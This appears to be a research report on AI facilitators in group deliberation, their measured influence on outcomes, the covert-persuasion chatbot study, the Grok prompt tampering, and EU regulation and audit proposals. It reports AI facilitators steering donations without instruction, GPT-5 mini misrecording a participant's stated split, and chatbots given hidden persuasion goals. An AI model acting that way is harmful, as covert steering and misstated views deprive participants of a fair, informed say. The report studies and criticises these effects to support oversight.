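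The first experiment, with 204 people in 68 groups, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini. All three had the same short prompt, which asked them to help the group agree on an exact split. There were no rounds without a facilitator.

The second experiment, with 675 people in 225 groups, used only Gemini. Each group had one round with no facilitator, one with a facilitator that summarised what people had said, and one with a facilitator that looked for six common problems, such as a silent member or agreement without reasons. The second facilitator usually responded to a problem with a question. Both facilitators had instructions in their prompts not to introduce their own ideas.

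| Second experiment, averages | No facilitator | Summarising facilitator | Questioning facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in agreement during the discussion (0–100 scale) | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Share given to the Global Fund for Women, compared with no facilitator | – | −3.8 points | −5.5 points |
| Satisfaction with the outcome (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
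| Messages from the three members | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality in members' number of messages (variance) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |

Neither facilitator significantly improved agreement. They had little room to do so, because at least half of the discussions without a facilitator ended in perfect agreement.

But the facilitators did seem to change where the money went. An equal share for one of three charities is about 33%, so a loss of 5.5 points is about a sixth of that share. If every round had counted equally, the two facilitators would have reduced the Global Fund for Women's donation by roughly $65, to the $712 it received from the second experiment. That is a small sum, but 5.5 points of a £1 million council budget would be £55,000.

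Nobody had told Gemini to disfavour a women's charity. After reading the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suspect that the facilitators made unusual proposals seem more reasonable by repeating them. This is plausible, because the shifts tended to be larger for charities on which people disagreed more. But repetition doesn't explain why the women's charity lost money under both facilitators, since repeating an unusual proposal could raise or lower a charity's share.

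One transcript from the first experiment shows a plainer kind of influence. GPT-5 mini opened the discussion with three ready-made splits of the donation, one of them labelled "urgent need", and a participant replied "option b". Another participant, under the pseudonym Swan, wanted 20% for rainforests and 40% each for children and Sudan. Swan then picked an option with the same numbers in a different order, and later clarified, "20 for rainforest". GPT-5 mini still recorded Swan's preference as 40% for rainforests. This error shifted about seven points from Sudan to rainforests in its proposed compromise, and the discussion ended four seconds later. Members still set their own final splits, so the mistake may not have affected the donation.

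### How much weight can the charity result bear?

The researchers had not planned to look for shifts between charities, and they call this analysis exploratory. With nine charities and two facilitators, they made 18 comparisons, so one would probably look significant at the usual 5% level by chance. The results for the women's charity were much stronger (p < 0.001). However, their test assumes independent observations, and three people who have just agreed on a split are not independent. They also compared final splits, not how far people had moved, so some of the difference could come from what people wanted at the start. The shift is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

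The evidence from the first experiment is weaker because the comparison groups came from the second experiment. Groups with Gemini gave more to an animal welfare charity than those groups, which had no facilitator.

Five minutes is also very short compared with the more than 21 hours that members of Ireland's biodiversity assembly spent in round-table discussions. More time might let people notice and resist a facilitator's influence, or give the facilitator more chances to exert it. The experiments had no human facilitators, so they can't show whether AI steers groups more than people do. In the Yale experiment, human facilitators who openly took sides moved some votes by about 20 points.

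All five researchers worked for Google DeepMind and so could have had a reason to play down awkward results, but they reported the steering in their summary and warned against judging such tools by user satisfaction. Their employer may have had more influence on what they tested, since the second experiment covered only Google's model. All the models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

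### Why satisfied participants are not a check

After the second experiment, participants were significantly more likely to prefer having a facilitator. Those who did mentioned inclusion 196 times in their written reasons, more than any other theme, while those who preferred no facilitator never mentioned it. Yet members' shares of the conversation were about as unequal with a facilitator as without one, and groups with a facilitator wrote slightly fewer messages overall.

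Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion", which goes a little beyond their data. Scores for feeling heard did not rise, so the sense of greater inclusion appears only in participants' explanations of their preferences. The researchers also write that participants trusted the process more, but their survey had no question about trust. Counting messages can also miss a real benefit, because a quiet member may be better included if the facilitator repeats her point and the others respond to it, even if she writes nothing more.

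People may also have been rewarding visible effort. In the first experiment, they preferred Gemini and GPT-5 mini to Claude Haiku, which wrote the least. GPT-5 mini averaged 579 words per discussion, nearly six times as many as the three group members combined.

The more basic problem is that participants can't know what their group would have decided without the facilitator. The 5.5-point shift is an average across many groups, and in any one group it would look like an ordinary compromise. Participants were equally satisfied in all three conditions, even though the groups divided the money differently. vTaiwan's participants can judge whether a summary is accurate because they know what they meant, but they have no similar way to tell whether a facilitator changed the result.

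This also matters because developers use participants' reactions to improve facilitators. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), which involved two of the same researchers, had a language model write and revise its own rules for facilitation. The model learned from participants' feedback, the groups' results and an AI judge's verdicts. In live discussions with 462 people, the resulting facilitator stepped in about 25% less often than facilitators with prompts written by the researchers, and participants reported less friction.

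One rule the new facilitator learned was to ask questions instead of offering numerical templates that could anchor a group, which might have prevented GPT-5 mini's ready-made splits. But Liu and colleagues report how often groups agreed on a charity, not which charities they chose, so their main results can't show whether the new facilitator steers less. A facilitator that pleased everyone while favouring one charity could do well on all their measures. Liu and colleagues accept that someone could misuse such a system to steer groups. Their main safeguard is that people can read the rules and see which ones the facilitator relied on for each decision.

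### Experiments with a right answer

A facilitator's effect is easier to judge when the group's task has a correct answer. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) asked 281 groups of five to choose a host city for a sports event. All the facts together favoured one city, but the facts each member received favoured another, so the group had to pool its information to find the best choice. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, gave some groups no help and others a written reminder to share information, an untrained human facilitator, or GPT-4o as facilitator. Including the human facilitators, 1,475 people took part.

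Groups with GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without help. Every member contributed a new fact in 61% of the GPT-4o groups, compared with 39% of the groups without help and 47% of those with a human facilitator. An AI facilitator can broaden participation, then, although it did not in the charity experiments. GPT-4o addressed individual members in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for human facilitators. Some people found this useful, and others felt singled out.

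The extra information did not lead to better decisions. The best city was chosen by 23% of the GPT-4o groups, compared with 31% without help and 30% with a human facilitator. With about 70 groups in each condition, these differences could easily be due to chance. But an experiment of this size could also miss a real effect of ten percentage points, so it isn't good evidence that facilitators leave decisions unchanged.

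A newer experiment did find a large effect. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 414 people in groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates, again from information they had to pool. GPT-5 summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members and raised an alternative when a group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. The researchers did not tell it which candidate was best. With GPT-5, 56.5% of groups unanimously chose the right candidate, compared with 32.6% without it.

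The better result may have come from the choice of interventions or their timing. GPT-5 intervened only when a model predicted that it would help, whereas GPT-4o sent a message every 90 seconds. The tasks and group sizes also differed, so comparing the two experiments can't establish why the results differed.

This 24-point change is also steering, even though GPT-5 had no information about the candidates. It was welcome because the groups became more accurate, but a town choosing between housing and a park has no correct answer to compare its decision with. A facilitator that challenges an early agreement there might protect a minority or obstruct a majority that had already made up its mind.

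Córdova and colleagues also compared advice that GPT-5 sent to the whole group with advice it sent to each member privately. With each version, 26 of 46 groups succeeded, but participants rated the shared facilitator higher, which is another sign that ratings do not reflect results. The private version would worry a public body more. One participant disliked that the AI "had different responses for every group member", and a member who sees only their own messages can't tell whether the facilitator is encouraging everyone equally.

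### When AI agents join the group

AI can also influence a group as an ordinary member. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 127 people played a description game in groups of 24 that included AI agents. Members were randomly paired, each described the same abstract shape in a sentence, and both earned more money if their sentences were similar. After 40 rounds with changing partners, a group could settle on a common description without anyone proposing one.

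With three agents in a group, agreement was 8% higher than in the all-human group. With eight agents it was 23% lower, because the people and agents didn't fully adapt to each other. Agreement recovered when agents made up three-quarters of the group, but the people had mostly moved towards the agents. The group with three agents used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the mostly AI group used words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical". People in the mostly AI group also said they agreed less with its final description.

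When a third of the members were agents, the agents scored 60.7% on a measure of who had spread the words that the group finally used. Chen and colleagues describe this as contributing 60.7% of the final words. But their formula adjusts for the number of agents and people, so 50% would mean that each had contributed in proportion to their numbers. The agents had more than a proportionate influence, but they did not necessarily supply most of the words.

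The researchers ran only one group for each mix of people and agents, and the mostly AI group had just six people, so the exact percentages may not be reliable. Describing a shape also involves no conflict of interest. The agents, which all ran on the same model, gained influence by starting with similar descriptions and changing them less than people did. Habermolt's agents also wrote similar opinions. If many agents like these joined a public discussion, their common habits could become the group's position without anyone arguing for it.

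### What if the operator wants to persuade people?

None of these experiments gave the AI a secret political goal. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested an everyday chatbot that had one. The participants, 3,160 registered voters from three American states, used the chatbot for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version with hidden instructions to argue against their existing view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

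Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction. The margin of error ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect on that question could be zero. Among other participants, who had first used an unmodified chatbot, a single conversation with one that openly argued against their view moved support by 21 points.

The covert version had few chances to persuade anyone because it raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject. Even users who encountered it changed their views much less than people who had the open conversation, probably because the covert arguments were brief.

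The organisers of a deliberation choose the question, so a facilitator would not have to wait for the subject to come up. The researchers in the chatbot experiment had far less control over the subject. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered basic income. The share rose to 60% over the next three weeks, after the researchers added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's chatbot.

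A side experiment is therefore a better guide to what a slanted facilitator might do. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed either to present social media favourably or to be balanced. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. This was about five times the covert effect on basic income and nearly half the effect of the open conversation. Some of the shift remained three weeks later.

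But people had these conversations alone. In a group, other members can object to a slanted summary or offer an argument that the facilitator left out. The covert chatbot also argued against each user's own opinion. A facilitator can't do that in a single message to people who disagree, but it could in private messages like those in the hiring experiment. The 21-point result is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a facilitator that is supposed to look neutral, and the 1-point result understates the risk.

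Users of the covert version rated it slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues see this as a commercial cost that might deter companies. It would be less of a deterrent to the operator of a deliberation, because participants can't switch to another facilitator without leaving. The difference in perceived bias was also only 0.12 points on a five-point scale, which the researchers could detect because their comparison group was large.

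Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion must appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can look for it by asking the same questions repeatedly. Such testing would help catch a facilitator that argues for one side. It would be less useful against one that asks one side more follow-up questions, because each question could seem fair on its own.

### The change to Grok's prompt

On 14 May 2025, Grok, a chatbot developed by Elon Musk's company xAI that answers users in public threads on the social network X, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. One user had asked how often HBO had changed its streaming service's name, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Another had asked about a baseball player's salary.

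xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that the change had bypassed its review process. xAI did not say what had happened to the person responsible.

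The incident shows how quickly one person with access to a prompt can alter a model's replies across many public conversations, though it is not evidence that Grok changed anyone's mind. xAI both developed and operated Grok, so no separate organisation stood between the prompt and the public.

People noticed quickly because Grok's replies had nothing to do with their questions. In a deliberation about land reform in South Africa, the same instruction could have produced replies that seemed relevant. Someone also deleted many of the replies within hours, removing much of the evidence, and xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

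xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks on employees who change them, and set up a team to watch for problems around the clock. It had already blamed an employee for an unapproved change in February, when Grok briefly suppressed sources that accused Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation. In July, Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed an instruction from its prompt, as NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports. Publishing prompts makes changes easier to spot, but it doesn't stop a company from approving a bad one.

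### One bias in a hundred groups

An unintended bias can affect just as many groups as a deliberate change. Human facilitators' independent biases mostly cancel out across groups, but the bias of a shared model does not, and this difference grows with the number of groups. Suppose a government holds 100 discussions on a proposal, and human facilitators' biases have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The average of 100 independent biases has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, but a single model with a 5-point bias would shift support by 5 points in every group.

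Shared training or political views would narrow that gap. If the correlation between any two human facilitators' biases is r, the standard deviation of the average for n facilitators is:

5 × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

Suppose the proposal would have 48% support without bias, so an upward shift of more than 2 points would give it a majority. For the table, suppose also that biases follow a bell curve and that each model's bias, like each person's, has a standard deviation of 5 points.

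| Who facilitates the 100 groups | Standard deviation of the overall shift | Chance of a false majority |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people with independent biases | 0.5 points | About 1 in 30,000 |
| 100 people whose biases have a correlation of 0.1 | 1.7 points | 11% |
| Four models with independent biases, 25 groups each | 2.5 points | 21% |
| One model | 5 points | 34% |

Even a small correlation between human facilitators' biases removes much of the advantage of having many facilitators, though they still do better than one model. Using several models helps only if their biases differ, which is doubtful if they were trained on similar data.

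A 5-point bias is near the top of the range that Parisi and colleagues measured, and the shifts for other charities were smaller. But the shifts went in both directions, and a commissioner would not know in advance how a model would affect the question it was commissioning.

A single deliberation is usually too small to show whether an AI facilitator changes what groups decide. To have a good chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point difference in support for a proposal, researchers would need about 1,600 people with the AI facilitator and another 1,600 without it, and more if members of a group influence one another. Few councils could run a test that large. A vendor whose facilitator serves hundreds of councils could do it much more easily, but it would have to decide whether to publish a result that might drive customers away.

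## European Union law: which duties reach a deliberation system

Unlike California, which wrote a law for one programme, the European Union has no law on deliberation, but its general laws on AI, online platforms and personal data cover parts of the process. Suppose a city asks residents about a plan to close some central streets to cars. It hires a European vendor whose software uses an American company's language model. Residents sign in with an email address, submit comments, vote on one another's comments and discuss the plan in small groups by text, with an AI facilitator. The software also filters and sorts the comments and writes a summary for the council.

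The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, gives each party different duties. The American company supplies a general-purpose model, the vendor is the "provider" of the finished system, and the city is its "deployer". As Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, the Act applies to companies that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based.

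### Is the consultation high-risk?

The Act's heaviest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, most of which Annex III lists by use. Point 8(b) covers systems intended to influence the result of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) require that the system be intended to have that influence and that people be directly exposed to its output.

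The traffic consultation meets only the second condition. Residents read the facilitator's messages, but clicking "agree" on a statement is not a vote in an election or referendum. The classification also depends on the purpose the provider states, for example in its instructions and marketing, not on the system's actual effect. A facilitator that accidentally moved support for the plan by five percentage points would still fall outside point 8(b). The classification would change if the facilitator judged residents' emotions from their faces or voices, because Annex III lists emotion recognition separately.

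Suppose the council puts the plan to a local referendum after the consultation. The draft guidelines cover local referendums, but whether the system is high-risk depends on what the vendor or the city intends it to do, so the timing alone does not put it in that category.

| What the system is for | High-risk under the draft guidelines? |
|---|---|
| Collecting residents' views and presenting them neutrally | Probably not |
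| Telling residents when and where to vote | No |
| Urging residents to vote | Probably, because turnout counts as voting behaviour |
| Telling residents whether "yes" or "no" fits their views | Probably, because it resembles a tool that matches voters to parties |
| Persuading residents to support the plan | Yes, whoever runs it |

An even-handed facilitator that urges everyone to vote could therefore be high-risk, while one with an unnoticed bias towards "yes" would not be.

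The hardest case is an AI-written summary of residents' arguments that the city mails to every voter. Its purpose is to help people decide, and choosing the best arguments takes more judgement than listing polling stations. The draft guidelines say adding human involvement does not change a system's purpose, but they also exclude tools that draft campaign slogans for party staff to review and publish. If officials edited the summary before printing it, the city could probably rely on that exclusion.

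*Intentionality Unlocked*, an analysis by the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), interprets the draft as covering a general-purpose chatbot that has no safeguard against answering questions about how to vote. EPD wants the Commission to state this more clearly in the final guidelines, due by the end of 2026. This matters for the city because a resident may well ask the facilitator how to vote, even if nobody designed it to give such advice.

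The city could also make the system high-risk by changing its prompt. If the vendor sells a neutral consultation tool and the city instructs it to win votes for the plan, the Act treats the city as the provider, with all of a provider's duties. But before anyone could enforce those duties, someone outside the city government would have to find out about the instruction.

High-risk status would bring some useful checks. The vendor would have to manage risks, examine its data for bias, keep technical documentation and build in automatic logging and human oversight. The city would have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using the system. However, the vendor would certify its own compliance, because the Act doesn't require an outside body to assess systems under point 8.

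These duties also do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, systems already on the market by then generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A city could therefore buy a high-risk system today, leave its design largely unchanged and use it in a 2029 referendum without these duties applying.

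### Manipulation, disclosure and the model's developer

Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans some manipulative AI whether or not it is high-risk. If the city's press office secretly told the facilitator to invent supportive remarks from other residents, that would be deceptive. The ban would cover it only if the deception also impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, led them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

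The Act's preamble mentions harm to health and to financial interests. A shopkeeper who was tricked into supporting a street closure and lost customers might have a case, but residents who only lost a fair say in the traffic plan probably would not. The ban applies even less clearly to the steering that Parisi and colleagues measured, in which a facilitator seems to have shifted donations without using any deceptive technique.

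Article 50 is more useful to the residents. Since 2 August 2026, the provider of a system that talks to people has had to design it so that they know it is an AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark AI-generated text in a form that software can detect. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add these marks. The marking duty does not cover standard editing or changes that leave the meaning substantially the same. vTaiwan's volunteers wanted only that sort of editing from their AI, but it changed the meaning of a comment about fraud.

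If the city publishes an AI-written summary to inform the public, it must disclose that an AI wrote it. It can omit the disclosure if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. An official who has not read the comments can correct the grammar but can't tell what the summary leaves out, so the exception may leave readers with an incomplete summary and no notice that an AI wrote it. The article does not require the city to publish the prompt, and it doesn't cover software that only filters, orders or sorts comments.

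The Act also requires the American developer to publish a summary of the data it trained the model on, have a copyright policy and give the vendor up-to-date documentation about what the model can and can't do. These duties took effect in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The developer must also record any methods it used to detect bias in its training data and give that information to regulators on request. But the Act's list of what the vendor must receive does not mention bias, and the city has no right to the documentation.

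Developers of the most powerful models must also assess risks to society as a whole. A voluntary code that the Commission supports lists harmful manipulation as one of these risks. The code focuses on influence over large populations or important decision-makers, so a developer could follow it carefully without testing how its model summarises a local debate about, for example, parking.

### Why the Digital Services Act leaves most platforms out

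The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, deals with public debate more directly. Article 34 requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes", as DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* explains. These companies must then reduce the risks they find. Article 37 requires an independent audit every year, and Article 40 gives approved researchers access to company data to study these risks.

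These duties apply only to services that the Commission designates, which must have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. A deliberation platform used by every resident of Poland would still fall below this threshold. The Bowling Green consultation had 7,890 participants. Even a consultation with 2,000 participants can decide a city's traffic plan, though the threshold makes sense for a law about risks to the whole of society.

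The model's developer may be large enough even when the platform is not. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced that ChatGPT would count as a very large search engine, with the extra duties applying by January 2027 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that this clearly covers ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million EU users, but that it is uncertain whether it covers the ordinary chat function. Neither function would normally include a vendor's separate product that runs on an OpenAI model. Researchers could therefore get data about ChatGPT but have no right to the city's prompts or comments.

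Smaller platforms have lighter duties, which national authorities enforce, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). One of these, Article 17, requires a service that hosts users' content to give reasons when it removes a comment or makes it less visible for breaking the rules, and to disclose whether software made the decision. This applies even to very small companies, but only if they have the user's contact details. Residents who sign in by email could therefore expect an explanation, while people whom Polis recognises only by a cookie could not.

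It is unclear whether a free city consultation counts as such a service. The DSA covers services that are normally paid for, even if someone other than the user pays. The vendor's paid contract with the city might be enough. If it is not, residents may have weaker rights when a city deletes their comments than when a commercial website does.

### What compulsory audits have shown

The DSA's audits are the best evidence so far on whether compulsory outside checks work for systems that influence public debate. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) records that 19 companies published their first audits at the end of 2024. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor.

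In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert reviewed the first 19 audits and found that only the social network X had received negative opinions on its duties to assess and reduce risks to society. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, found basic gaps in how X had examined the effects of its content recommendations, moderation and advertising. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties and hired another firm, BDO, for the next audit. BDO gave no opinion on any duty that the Commission was already investigating.

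BDO was following guidance from an industry group, and auditors had withheld similar opinions on AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first round. The auditors may well have feared contradicting the Commission rather than losing a client. Either way, the public got no opinion on the platforms that most worried regulators.

A cautious auditor can also make its client look worse than a vague auditor would. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. KPMG gave TikTok a negative conclusion because it could not get enough evidence to confirm that the platform's recommendation controls had worked throughout the audit period. EY gave YouTube a positive conclusion after writing that it had validated how the platform tells children from adults, but it reported no method or accuracy figure. The researchers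 saw only the public versions of the reports, from which readers can't tell whether EY had better evidence than it published.

KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark* (2026) reports that positive opinions rose from 72% to 79% in the second year and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. These and the opinions that were positive with comments add up to 100% in both years, so the figures seem to leave out duties on which an auditor gave no opinion. If so, a company could improve the average by replacing an auditor that gave negative opinions with one that gave none.

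The audits have not obviously made platforms take civic discourse more seriously. The European Partnership for Democracy (EPD) and the Civil Liberties Union for Europe compared the first two rounds of companies' risk reports. EPD's *The Digital Services Act* reports "no meaningful evolution" in how companies described and dealt with threats to civic discourse and elections.

Audits can still put a disagreement on the public record, even when they don't change a company's decision. Scott and Jahangir (2026) write in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that, in the third round, FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub argued that age checks across its whole site would drive people to less safe sites. FTI rejected that argument, but Pornhub still refused to introduce the checks.

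Researchers' access to data may be the better tool, because the company does not choose who investigates or what they ask. Vermeulen and Lemoine cite AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit using this access to study whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. No similar right covers ordinary deliberation platforms, so researchers such as Gelauff depend on what operators choose to publish.

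### Political opinions as personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no size threshold, so it applies to the city's consultation from the first comment that the city can link to a person. It treats political opinions as sensitive data, like health records. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that information counts as sensitive even if it reveals a sensitive characteristic only indirectly. Fifty votes by one person on taxes, cars and climate policy would probably reveal that person's political opinions, though a single comment about a bus lane may not.

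The city would therefore need residents' explicit consent or another recognised ground, such as a law that permits the processing for reasons of substantial public interest. It must assess the risks before handling such data on a large scale. Its contract must limit the vendor to following the city's instructions, so the vendor could not decide on its own to train its products on the comments. The city would also need a valid legal basis for transferring the comments to the American company.

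Residents can ask for a copy of their personal data, which might help them check the AI's work. In 2017 the Court of Justice held that an examiner's notes on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data, so a resident could probably ask which category the AI gave her comment, if the city had kept the comment linked to her name. Contributors to the Grand Débat could not find this out. But each resident could see only her own result, so residents could detect a bias against one group only if many of them compared results.

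Privacy can also make bias harder to detect, as it did in Bowling Green, where the project stored no demographic data. The Digital Omnibus reduces this problem by letting providers and deployers of any AI system use sensitive data to find and correct bias, under strict safeguards and only where strictly necessary. The bias must be likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause unlawful discrimination. A summary that treated disabled residents' comments worse than others' might qualify, but one that favoured cyclists over drivers probably would not.

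### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the treaty closest to the subject. Its parties must take measures to protect people's fair access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. They must also provide for risk assessments, remedies and some notice that people are dealing with an AI. These duties fit the city's consultation much better than a rule about influencing elections does.

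But the convention binds governments and the EU, and lets them choose the measures. The Council of Europe (2026) reports that the EU ratified it on 15 May. It takes effect about three months after five parties, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it. In June 2026, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, still gave no date for the EU. The EU plans to carry out the convention through the AI Act and other existing laws, so for residents it will probably add little to those laws.

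### What the city can still decide freely

For the original consultation, with no referendum, EU law leaves most of the control points to the city and its vendor.

| Control point | What EU law requires | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Nothing specific | The city can leave out a cheaper alternative to closing streets |
| Recruiting residents | Lawful use of personal data | Participants need not resemble the city |
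| Informing them | A chatbot must identify itself as AI | The briefing need not be balanced |
| Admitting comments | Possibly reasons for a removal | The city defines "off topic" |
| Ordering comments and speakers | Little or nothing for a small platform | Some views can get less attention |
| Grouping opinions | Probably access to one's own category | Nobody has to test the categories |
| Summarising | Disclosure of published AI text, with an exception | A minority view can disappear |
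| Reporting to the council | Nothing specific | The council need not respond |

National law may fill some of these gaps. For example, residents could use freedom-of-information law to ask for the prompt, although the vendor might object that the prompt is a trade secret.

There is a good case against closing the remaining gaps with heavier regulation. Suppose every deliberation tool needed a yearly audit costing €50,000. A vendor with 500 councils as customers would pay €100 per council, while a group like vTaiwan, with five to seven active volunteers, would probably have to stop. Cities would then depend on fewer vendors and perhaps fewer models, which would make a shared bias more dangerous. The EU delayed the high-risk duties on the grounds that compliance had proved a heavier burden than expected, and the DSA's audits give little reason to require more.

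Strict rules for AI could also push a city back to hiring a consultancy whose staff sort the comments by hand. They would make the same choices and might keep fewer records. Voters can at least remove a council that ignores them, which they can't do to the owner of a social network.

This argument is much weaker against simple disclosure. Publishing the model's name, the prompt and the rejected comments, with personal details removed, might take an official a day or two. A law could put that duty on the city instead of the volunteers who wrote the software, and exempt consultations that have no bearing on a public decision.

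## Proposals for auditing and accountability

A resident who suspects that an AI moderator has steered a deliberation can usually see the question, her own contribution and the final report. She can tell whether the report misrepresents her, but not whether it leaves out fifty other people who agreed with her. The law requires audits of few deliberation platforms, so she depends on what the operator chooses to publish. Researchers have proposed tests that could provide evidence of whether the moderator steered the deliberation, and lawyers and political scientists have proposed ways to make someone act on that evidence. Tests of written summaries cost little but need data that operators can usually keep private. Tests of live facilitators cost much more.

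### Tracing a summary back to its sources

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, by Wajdi Zaghouani of Northwestern University in Qatar, is the most detailed proposal, but it reports no results from a working system. Under the proposal, software would group contributions by meaning, a language model would draft a summary, and participants could challenge the draft before voting on it.

Coverage measures how well the draft represents each group of opinions. The software splits the draft into clauses and compares every clause with every contribution, giving a score close to 1 when the meanings are similar. Each group receives the score of its best match, and coverage is the weighted average of these scores:

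coverage = w₁ × m₁ + w₂ × m₂ + …

Here, m is a group's best match and w is the group's weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Suppose a draft about the disused bus depot scores 0.9 for housing, 0.8 for a park and 0.4 for reopening the bus station. With equal weights, coverage is 0.70. If 60% of residents want housing, 30% a park and 10% the bus station, and the weights follow those shares, coverage rises to 0.82 for the same draft. An operator who published only the average could make it hard to see that a draft leaves out a minority's view. Zaghouani suggests flagging any group that scores below 0.7, which would include the bus station group, but says the threshold should be calibrated using people's judgements.

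Erasure measures how much criticism is missing from a draft. It adds up the distance between each criticism flagged as important and the closest clause in the draft, giving more weight to the most important criticisms. The score depends on who does the flagging. If the operator does it, a criticism it never flags can't raise the score.

Both measures also rely on software that can confuse a statement with its opposite. Lazar and Manuali (2024) make this point in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* about an older measure that counts overlapping words, since deleting a "not" reverses a sentence's meaning but may barely change its score. Software that compares meanings is less crude, but it could still rate "residents want the bus station" and "residents don't want the bus station" as similar.

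Provenance is a record that links each clause to the contributions it came from. A participant could use it to see which clauses her comment influenced, and a reader could use it to find the source of a clause. A typical entry might list a clause as "likely influenced by contributions 47 and 92", with a confidence of 0.78.

Similar wording doesn't prove that a comment influenced a clause, so the software would also remove the comment, generate the clause again and look for changes. Zaghouani calls this knockout regeneration. Language models make partly random choices, so the wording may change anyway, and the results must be compared with reruns that keep every comment. Duplicates are a bigger problem. If forty residents ask for the bus station, removing one request will probably change nothing, and each of the forty will seem to have had no influence. The software would have to remove all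 forty at once. If the clause still didn't change, the model had probably ignored them from the start. Provenance is therefore better at explaining what is in a summary than at finding what is missing.

The blueprint estimates that computing would cost about $80 for 5,000 participants and that a facilitator would spend four hours on the work. The loss of privacy may be a bigger drawback, because detailed records could make people less candid. California's state employees, for example, might say less about their managers if every clause could be traced to a numbered comment.

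### Agreeing on the rules and challenging the text

The software would choose between drafts by combining four scores for each: likely endorsement, coverage, representation of minority groups, and erasure. Before the deliberation, facilitators and participants' representatives would agree on a range for each score's weight. This would stop an operator from inventing a new rule after seeing the drafts, but a wide range would still leave the operator plenty of room to adjust the weights.

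Suppose draft A scores 0.8 for endorsement and 0.4 for minority representation, while draft B scores 0.6 and 0.7, and nothing else differs. If endorsement has 70% of the weight, A wins by 0.68 to 0.63. If the two scores have equal weight, B wins by 0.65 to 0.60. If the permitted range includes both weightings, whoever sets the final weights can pick the winner. Zaghouani wants facilitators to be able to adjust the weights as the discussion progresses, so a stronger version of this safeguard would fix the exact weights before each round.

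Each participant could also challenge at least three clauses per round, and slightly more if they belonged to a small group. The software would offer two or three new wordings, and a human facilitator would handle any remaining dispute. In Zaghouani's example, 12 of 200 participants in a transport discussion care mainly about disability access. The draft mentions "inclusive design" but not wheelchair-accessible vehicles, so one of the 12 challenges the clause and chooses a better version. A right to challenge lets one person act alone, unlike a vote on the whole summary such as vTaiwan's.

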